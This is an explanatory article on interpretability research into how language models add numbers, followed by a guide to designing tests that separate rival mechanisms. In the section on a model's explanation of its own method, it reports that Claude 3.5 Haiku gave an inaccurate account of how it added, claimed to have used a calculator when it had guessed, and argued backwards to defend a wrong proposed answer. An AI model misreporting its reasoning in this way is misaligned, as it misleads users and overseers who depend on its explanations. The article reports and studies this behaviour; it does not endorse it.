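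Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The evidence against memorisation is good, since each neuron responds to a pattern that many problems share. The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has to combine the two numbers in some way or receive a result from earlier layers, and naming the rule does not explain how that result is computed. They also defined the types of rule by looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the models.

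### Numbers on several circles

The circular code offers an explanation of how a model could combine the numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes the code in terms of remainders. The mod-10 circle has ten positions, 36 degrees apart, and 17 has the same position as 7, its remainder after division by 10. The mod-5 circle has five positions, 72 degrees apart, and the mod-2 circle has one for even numbers and one for odd numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle:

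| Circle | Position of 17 | Position of 6 | Position of the sum | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 180° + 0° = 180° |
| Mod 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 144° + 72° = 216° |
| Mod 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 (13 − 10) | 252° + 216° = 468°, or 108° |

These three circles show only that the answer ends in 3, so it could be 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on. Larger circles have to supply the other digits. On the mod-100 circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 17 is at 61.2 degrees and 6 is at 21.6 degrees. Their sum is at 82.8 degrees, the position of 23. Adding the angles this way requires no separate step for carrying.

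The mod-100 circle could be enough on its own if its angles were exact. But if the correct answer were 23 and the model's angle were 5 degrees too large, the nearest position would be 24. The smaller circles can correct this mistake, because 23 is the only nearby number that ends in 3. Goodfire suggests that this is why the model has the smaller circles, but treats the question as open.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of this code in GPT-J's activations for single numbers. Parts of the activations repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and another part rose steadily with the size of the number. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, so they describe the whole representation as a helix. Its nine components are the number itself and a sine and a cosine for each of the four periods.

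To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations at the first number with those of a different number. The score of the answer that would be correct with the new number rose by 8.34 at the most effective layer. It rose by 7.21 when they used activations rebuilt from only the nine components of the helix. Activations rebuilt from nine powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on), which give a smooth curve without circles, raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

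Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in three stages, which they call the Clock algorithm after a similar procedure in small networks. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The evidence for the first and last stages is fairly direct, since the parts involved behave much as expected from the helix. For example, when formulas based on the helix replaced the inputs of the most important neurons, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with those neurons alone.

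The middle stage is the addition itself, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how it works. They suspect that the model uses a standard formula:

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

For 17 and 6 on the mod-10 circle, the angles are 252 and 216 degrees, so this gives

(−0.309 × −0.809) − (−0.951 × −0.588) = −0.309

which is the cosine of 108 degrees, as in the table. But they could not isolate this calculation in the model, and small networks that add remainders sometimes use a different method, nicknamed the Pizza, with the same kind of circles. The circular representation therefore has better support than any particular procedure for adding with it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and they allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods at work.

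### One component for sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's post, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months on a circle of their own, so the obvious hypothesis had been that the model starts at August and goes halfway round.

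They first used interchange interventions to find where the model turns the inputs into an answer. For example, they copied the information about the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". The model should then answer "December", two months after October. Swaps made just before the neurons in layer 18 worked in more than 95 per cent of cases. Just after those neurons, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, but the researchers could swap the answer itself almost perfectly. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

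Next, they copied activations from one kind of task to another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers in this direction produced the predicted number or that number plus 100 in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month.

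These transfers are strong evidence against a circle of twelve months, on which 9 and 21 would share a position because both correspond to September. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations into an ordinary sum, the model gave different numbers for the two. The new account also makes sense of some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but the transfer showed that it had computed the correct sum for 63 per cent of month questions of this kind. In this example, it had presumably reached 30 and then failed to convert it to June.

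The answers that were too large by 100 fit the circular code. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The model can usually distinguish such sums, so it must represent the hundreds in some other way, perhaps through the straight part of the helix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is unnecessary for months, where the sums are always small.

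They then traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in layer 18. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent, mainly because of errors when both numbers were large. Of the 28 neurons, 16 were also important for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. (One further neuron was important for hours but not for sums.)

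Each neuron belongs to a group that works on one circle. For example, two neurons deal with odd and even sums. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as an even number when the correct answer was odd. This supports Goodfire's suggestion that small circles make the answer more precise.

The neurons also suggest how the model might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in this part of Llama multiplies two readings of its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. One combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neurons for each circle then push the result in different directions, and the pushes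 add up to the correct position. The formula for adding angles requires products of this kind, but nobody has shown that the neurons follow it. The pattern is less tidy for ordinary sums, because both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers.

### How far the word "calculator" fits

The 28 neurons take two numbers and are central to producing their sum, but Feucht and colleagues have not shown that the neurons return the exact sum, as a calculator must. In another experiment, the researchers set the positions on the circles directly. For example, they tried to change the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 so that the model would answer "June" instead of "July". This worked only after they made the circles ten times their normal size. At normal size, other parts of the model apparently have enough influence to preserve the original answer. Goodfire accordingly calls its account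 compelling but incomplete.

Feucht and colleagues also tested only a narrow range of problems. They used sums of numbers up to 100 and questions that count forwards, but not questions such as "what month is four months before July?" They did not investigate how the model turns 14 into February. When they asked Llama directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, it did badly, even though it answers most questions about weekdays, months and hours correctly. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four operations, roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons were not important for any other operation. Nothing in these results suggests that the component in layer 18 can switch from adding to multiplying, as a pocket calculator can, so "adder" would be a more accurate name for it.

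Reuse has the best support of the four claims that "it contains a calculator" might express. In Llama, the same neurons matter for sums, months, weekdays and hours, and a result from one task has the predicted effect in another. Two separate procedures that happened to give the same answers would not explain this. Goodfire argues that training favours reuse because a model has a limited number of weights, which resembles Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search. However, the finding comes from a single model, and all four tasks involve adding small whole numbers.

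Output match is easy to establish for sums up to 100, which Llama nearly always gets right. Generality is more doubtful, since accuracy drops to 82 per cent on questions about months, and most of the errors are on questions that count past the end of the year. On process match, the evidence favours addition on circles over column addition or recall, but it does not establish the exact calculation or the role of the rest of the model.

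### Rules and circles in the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models use a single coherent algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark claim to have found one for addition. Yet both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama. Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different levels of detail. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 implements one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules and also marks a position on the mod-5 circle.

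A complete set of such rules can amount to an algorithm. Two numbers can have only 25 different pairs of remainders after division by 5, so a system with a correct rule for each pair can find the remainder of any sum of two numbers. Column addition also relies on memorised facts, the 100 sums of two single digits, but it is an algorithm because those facts cover every case and a fixed procedure combines them. Showing that a model's neurons store simple rules therefore does not show that the model lacks an algorithm. Researchers also need to know whether the rules cover every case and how the model combines them.

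In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format, then selected those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer and setting the others to their averages nearly restored the full model's faithfulness score. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

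They also classified the shared neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' method. For addition problems written in symbols, nearly four-fifths of the labels described the result, such as its digits, remainder or range, and most of the others described one operand. This fits the idea that many of the "rules" are parts of a representation of the sum. In Llama 3 8B, layer 19 was the first at which a probe could read the answer in most cases, just after the layer where Feucht and colleagues located the addition in Llama 3.1. Neurons in later layers, such as the one that responds to results between 150 and 180, may therefore help turn a finished result into an answer rather than compute that result.

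However, the labels often changed between formats. Of the shared neurons for addition, 53.9 per cent received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Partial matches were more common, since a neuron can have several labels, and the label overlap between any two formats averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neurons are evidently similar across formats, but a label such as "responds to results in this range" may describe a neuron's behaviour better in one format than in another.

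Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers infer that the formats use one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state.

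The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because both attempts involved the same numbers and the researchers copied activations from layers where the answer may already have been present. They could have corrected the error just by copying the right answer, even if the model had computed it differently for the two formats in earlier layers. Feucht and colleagues' transfers are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism because they also show that the inputs stop being separate at the same layer in every task.

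These results only partly resolve the conflict. The circles explain sums of small numbers well, but Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained integer division and multiplication by 1.5 less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations. A model may have a fairly systematic way of adding small numbers and a looser collection of rules for other calculations.

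### Carries in longer sums

Some models read and write numbers one digit at a time, and column addition is a more plausible mechanism for them. A transformer can add reliably. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one specifically to add long whole numbers, and report that they verified its algorithm and circuit, including rare cases. General language models are much less reliable with long sums. They write the answer from left to right, whereas the schoolbook method starts on the right, so they have to anticipate each carry before writing the digits that produce it.

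In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied addition in Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that most wrong digits were off by exactly 1. They propose that the model adds each column fairly accurately but only estimates the carry.

Their smaller example, 123 + 392 + 136, shows how the estimate would work. The columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. To write the hundreds digit, the model has to know how much the two columns on the right contribute:

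14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding 1.51 down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues call 1.51 the *carry potential*, and suppose that the model's estimate of it contains a small random error. At 1.51, such an error doesn't change the carry. But if the next two columns add up to 9 and 8, the carry potential is 0.98, and a slight overestimate wrongly produces a carry.

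The errors did cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number. A random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the data best. This model predicts an error rate of about 34 per cent for a carry potential of 0.98, about 2 per cent for 0.90 and practically zero for 1.51. A system that carried exactly would not show this pattern, but one that looked only one column ahead might show something similar, since it would miss a carry when the next column adds up to 9 and a carry from the column after it brings the total to 10. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed such a mechanism for language models in *The Lookahead Limitation*.

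Evidence from inside the model also suggests that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the last layer, and calculated each digit from the two readings. This gave the correct digit 86.7 per cent of the time, about as often as the model itself. Substituting the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent, whereas substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

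Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations in the last layer towards those typical of a higher carry, and the output changed to the next digit. This is weak evidence about how the model carries, because the last layer directly determines the output. Pushing it towards the typical state for the digit 5 would favour a 5 under almost any explanation of how the model carries. The researchers acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that performs the addition.

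Their account includes column sums and carries, like the schoolbook method, but the model estimates the carry from several columns at once instead of passing a whole number from one column to the next. This does not contradict the work on Llama, which concerns numbers small enough to form a single token. Two language models can add in different ways, partly because they receive the numbers in different forms.

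### A model's explanation of its own method

Unlike most of the other systems discussed so far, a language model can also describe how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path produced an estimate of about 92. A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

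The two paths resemble Llama's circles, where the large circles give a number's approximate size and the small ones its last digit. But Lindsey and colleagues used a different method. They traced the steps in a "replacement model", which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. In this model, parts that are easier to interpret replace some of the original parts and approximate what they do, so the traced steps may differ in places from those of the original model.

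A language model's explanation of how it adds is poor evidence that it uses the schoolbook method. People who explain a sum in writing usually describe that method, so a model that has learned from their writing would probably describe it too, however it adds. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, as it is for a correct answer.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a report on the DeepLearning.AI website, summarises a more extreme case from the same study. On a harder problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the tracing showed that it had guessed. When the researchers gave the model a proposed solution to check, it defended an incorrect answer in its written reasoning, and the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the proposal.

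Written steps can still be good evidence if they come before the answer. An explanation that comes afterwards cannot have helped to produce the answer. But if a model writes out the column sums and carries first, they become part of the input from which it produces the answer. Researchers can change one of the written carries and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If it does, the model is using what it wrote, although this does not show how it added the digits in each column.

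## How to design a test that separates rival mechanisms

A test, such as changing a written carry, can separate rival mechanisms only when they would produce different results. Researchers therefore need to work out each mechanism's result before running the test.

### The order of work

1. State which claim is at issue: output match, generality, process match or reuse.
2. Write down the rivals precisely enough to simulate. "It estimates the total" is too vague, because a simulation has to produce an answer to every problem, including the wrong answers.
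3. Find inputs on which the rivals disagree.
4. Predict errors as well as successes, as in signature testing.
5. Test the predictions on fresh inputs. A researcher who noticed a pattern in one set of answers cannot use the same answers to confirm it.
6. State the range of inputs over which the result holds.

### Three adders

Suppose that a system adds two-digit numbers and is nearly always right. The claim at issue is process match, and there are three rivals. A *column adder* adds the ones and then the tens, but sometimes loses the carry. An *estimator* combines the rough size of the total with an exact last digit, much like the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A *recaller* looks up the sum in memory and sometimes retrieves the answer to a neighbouring sum, such as 27 + 47 instead of 27 + 48. These are their typical mistakes:

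| Sum | Column adder | Estimator | Recaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 48 = 75 | 65 | 65 or 85 | 74 or 76 |
| 32 + 45 = 77 | None, as there is no carry to lose | 67 or 87 | 76 or 78 |

An answer of 65 to the sum 27 + 48 is evidence against the recaller, but it could come from either of the other two mechanisms. The sum 32 + 45 is more useful because it requires no carrying, so an error of exactly 10 is evidence for the estimator.

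A real column adder might occasionally be off by exactly ten on a sum without a carry, perhaps because it misread a digit. Suppose that such errors make up 80 per cent of the estimator's mistakes on these sums and 5 per cent of the column adder's. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the estimator by 80/5 = 16, and three in a row multiply them by 16³ = 4,096. A researcher who had thought the column adder 100 times as likely would now favour the estimator by about 41 to 1. Any other mistake on these sums would divide the odds by 95/20 = 4.75.

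This calculation uses only the kinds of mistake, so the researcher doesn't need to know how often each adder goes wrong. Collecting the mistakes may still take time. If the system gets one such sum in 50 wrong, the researcher will need about 150 sums to collect three mistakes.

The figure of 4,096 also assumes that the mistakes are independent. A column adder that tends to misread 4 as 3 would answer 67 to both 32 + 45 and 35 + 42, and the researcher would count the same error twice. The fresh sums should therefore contain different digits. Even then, the result applies only to two-digit sums without a carry, since the system may add other numbers differently.

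### Checking the analysis on simulated data

Before testing the real system, researchers can check whether their analysis would identify the right mechanism if it were among the rivals. In model recovery, they simulate each rival, fit all the rivals to each set of simulated data, and see whether the analysis picks the one that produced them. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend collecting the results in a confusion matrix.

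For the three adders, suppose a researcher uses only 27 + 48 and waits for one mistake. To keep the example simple, assume that each adder makes only its typical mistakes and that the estimator is equally likely to answer 65 or 85.

| Adder that made the mistake | Column adder fits best | Estimator fits best | Recaller fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column adder | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimator | 50% | 50% | 0% |
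| Recaller | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The analysis always identifies the column adder correctly, but it also misidentifies the estimator as a column adder half the time. If the three mechanisms are equally likely initially and the column adder fits best, the probability that a column adder made the mistake is 100/(100 + 50), or 67 per cent. The estimator would answer 65 three times in a row in only one case out of eight, so after three such mistakes the probability rises to 89 per cent. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities an inversion matrix.

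Their own example shows how far the two tables can differ. A participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The five candidate models are:

- pressing buttons at random
- repeating a choice after a reward and otherwise switching
- learning each machine's value from its rewards
- repeating recent choices regardless of reward
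- a mixture of learning values and repeating choices

The analysis correctly identified data from random pressing every time, but data from the mixture only 30 per cent of the time. But when random pressing fitted best, there was only a 54 per cent chance that it had produced the data, compared with 97 per cent for the mixture when that fitted best.

Part of the reason is that Wilson and Collins penalised models for complexity, using the Bayesian information criterion:

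BIC = −2 ln(L) + k ln(T)

Here L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of choices. The model with the lowest score is preferred. The mixture has four parameters and the value learner has two, so with 1,000 choices the mixture scores better only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable. If participants have only a weak tendency to repeat choices, the mixture may not reach that threshold. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less random, the models became much easier to distinguish. Researchers should therefore simulate participants whose choices are about as random as those of the real ones.

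Poor recovery is a reason to change the experiment before collecting data. Good recovery is possible even with a fairly long list of models. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compares 12 models of how people revise their beliefs and reports strong recovery for nearly all of them.

### Inputs chosen because models disagree

A researcher can choose by hand a sum that involves no carry, but it is much harder to guess which inputs will make two large image-recognition networks disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed using a computer to search for such inputs. A controversial stimulus is an input, such as an image, to which two or more models give clearly different responses.

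Golan and colleagues explain why ordinary images may not be enough to separate rival mechanisms. Suppose owners photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. It would agree with people on new photographs taken the same way, even though people don't use those traces.

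To create a controversial image of a digit, the computer starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to increase a score. In its simplest form, the score for an image that model A should see as a 7 and model B as a 3 is

score = the smaller of P(7 according to A) and P(3 according to B)

If model A gives a probability of 0.9 that an image shows a 7, and model B gives a probability of 0.8 that it shows a 3, the image's score is the smaller of the two, 0.8. If both models give a probability of 0.9 to a 7, B can give at most 0.1 to a 3, so the score is at most 0.1. A person who looks at a high-scoring image cannot agree with both models, so the person's response counts against at least one of them.

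A test that separates two rival mechanisms may count against both. When Golan and colleagues paired networks trained only to label images, the test images often looked meaningless to people, even though each network confidently classified them as digits. One of these networks made this kind of mistake even though its training had included images without digits.

Golan and colleagues then showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and asked them to rate how likely each image was to contain each digit. Of nine models, a generative model best predicted the ratings. It learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well each digit accounts for it. This model also had a separate network for each digit, which might have explained its success, but giving one of the other models the same structure did not make its responses more like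 people's.

In a second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best of seven models combined classification with learning what images look like. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also include a generative process. The evidence for this is limited, because the true model should also be the best at predicting people's responses to ordinary images, and in both experiments other models predicted those better.

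Golan, Siegelman and colleagues have since applied the method to language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* compares nine language models using pairs of sentences for which two models disagreed about which was more likely. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) extends the method to brain scans, because two kinds of model had made nearly identical predictions about the brain's response to natural sounds.

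In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes that fool many networks. Some earlier studies suggested that such training makes networks more like human vision. The researchers searched only among the outputs of a network that generates fairly realistic pictures, to avoid meaningless images. They produced 1,008 images that two classifiers placed in different categories, such as lion and race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories.

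Each classifier agreed with between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of people's choices on the images designed to test it, while the majority view of other participants agreed with 85.0 to 86.8 per cent. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50 per cent, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared, so that average is not evidence of guessing. The individual scores are informative because no classifier stood out. If one had predicted people's choices as well as other people did, at about 86 per cent, the remaining three would have averaged about 38 per cent.

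Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 similar models that had not been used to create the images, so nothing forced their average towards 50 per cent. These models agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. This is better evidence of a real gap, although the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images that divided models of this type.

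A search for controversial inputs will fail if the rivals agree on every input. Researchers then need other evidence, such as the learning speeds that Morrison and colleagues measured in networks that computed 2x + 2. In another experiment, Morrison and colleagues trained 60 networks to classify pictures of four shapes, which the task divided into two groups. A network could detect each shape separately or each group as a whole. Learning a new grouping should be harder for a network that detects whole groups. By this standard, 29 of the networks detected groups and 24 detected single shapes, though their accuracy did not show the difference. The method doesn't work on a system that can't learn, and its result can depend on how the system learns. In a small hand-built network, changing only the learning rule changed which algorithm the method identified.

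### When the true mechanism is not on the list

The ratio of 4,096 favours the estimator over the column adder, but it doesn't show that the system is an estimator. A system could instead count up from the first number in tens and then in ones: 42, 52, 62, 72, then 73 to 77. If it skipped or repeated a ten, it too would be wrong by exactly ten. Wilson and Collins warn that any comparison can only find the best of the models researchers considered, and that infinitely many others exist.

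The counter is easy to test once someone has thought of it. The sums 32 + 45 and 62 + 15 have the same total, but the counter needs four steps of ten for the first and one for the second. If each step goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, its answers will be off by ten on about 8 per cent of sums like the first and 2 per cent of sums like the second. An estimator whose accuracy depends only on the total would do equally well on both.

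Researchers can also look for signs that a rival mechanism is missing before they know what it is. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) recommend simulating the best-fitting model and checking whether it reproduces the behaviour the experiment was meant to explain. They illustrate this with a task in which one of two symbols usually brings a reward, until the symbols swap roles after 15 trials. They simulated a learner that gradually updates the value of each symbol, then fitted two simpler models to its choices. One model repeats a choice if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't, while the other tends to repeat its last choice regardless of reward.

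The repetition model predicted the choices better because the learner often repeated itself. Palminteri and colleagues compare this to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. But when they simulated the repetition model making its own choices, it could not adapt to the swap, so the model that predicted the choices better lacked the ability under study. They point out that such a failure counts against a model permanently, whatever models researchers propose later, while success is always provisional. In their survey of about 300 studies, as many as 82 per cent of those that used computational models reported no simulations.

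Golan and colleagues instead estimated how well any model could do, given that people differ, by predicting each person's ratings from the average ratings of the others. None of their models reached this level, so all of them lacked something. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes another option, which is to train a flexible neural network to predict people's behaviour. If the network predicts new data much better than the best model on the list, that model's errors are not just random variation.

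These checks can expose gaps in the list but cannot show that it is complete. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using computers to generate many candidate models, which should leave fewer gaps. A longer list will probably also include more models that predict the same behaviour, and the article suggests using brain recordings to choose among those.

### Systems that mix or switch mechanisms

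A child may recall small sums and add larger ones in columns. Some of the child's wrong answers will be off by one and others by ten. If a researcher pools them, the mechanism that seems to fit best will depend on how many sums of each size the test contained.

One remedy is to include the mixture as a rival, as Wilson and Collins did with their slot machines. Their mixture gives each machine one score for its learned value and another for how often the participant has chosen it recently, then adds the two, so both influence every choice. The analysis recognised this mixture only 30 per cent of the time, so a researcher who finds that a single mechanism fits best shouldn't rule out others.

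If the child chooses a method by the size of the sum, answers wrong by one should cluster among the small sums and answers wrong by ten among the large ones, whereas choosing at random would spread both kinds of mistake across small and large sums alike. Researchers should decide how to divide the sums before looking at the mistakes, or confirm the division on new sums, because some way of sorting existing mistakes will nearly always produce a pattern. They should also analyse each person separately, because the combined results of a group in which half the members recall answers and half add in columns can look like those of a group in which everyone does both.

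### Fits that can absorb any result

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case, a model with one parameter for each choice, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing about the next choice. The estimator would predict almost as little if a researcher responded to an answer of 74 by also allowing the last digit to be wrong. The usual remedies are to fix the parameters before the test, penalise extra ones, or fit the model on some of the data and test it on the rest.

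Testing on new data doesn't always solve the problem. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) examines a common way of comparing vision networks with people. Participants see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Researchers then fit a linear transformation of a network's activations for the same pictures, so that the network's predicted choices match people's as closely as possible. For a layer with 1,000 units, the transformation can contain a million adjustable numbers.

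Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements in this way. They then used each network to simulate judgements that varied about as much as people's, and refitted all 20 from scratch. The network that had produced the judgements predicted them best in fewer than 80 per cent of the simulations, even with millions of simulated trials and pictures held out of the fitting. That is still much better than guessing, which would be right 5 per cent of the time. However, the mistakes consistently favoured certain networks, so repeating an experiment could produce the same wrong winner.

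The transformation was part of the cause, because it changed which pictures each network treated as similar. Stricter limits on the fit make the networks easier to tell apart but the predictions less accurate. Choosing the pictures more carefully may also help, since Avitan and Golan used random sets. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), sets of faces chosen to be controversial separated the predictions of six models much more clearly than random sets did.

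### Imprecision or a different method

A system may use the named method and still fail because it carries out the steps imprecisely. To allow for this, researchers can add noise to each rival mechanism and work out how its errors should grow. A column adder that loses 2 per cent of its carries will fail on 2 per cent of sums that need one carry and about 10 per cent of sums that need five. A system that looks only one column ahead for a carry should instead fail nearly every time on particular arrangements of digits.

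Palminteri and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns and judged which of two categories the whole sequence came from. Their choices varied more than those of an ideal observer. This variability should have been the same for all sequences if participants combined the evidence perfectly and erred only in choosing a response, but should have increased steadily with the number of patterns if each step of the inference was slightly inaccurate. It did increase, which supports the second explanation.

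Another remedy is to give the system the quantity it may be handling imprecisely. If a child gets long sums wrong, a teacher can write in the correct carries. A child who adds in columns but loses track of carries should then get nearly all the sums right, while the carries would be little help to a child who estimates the total.
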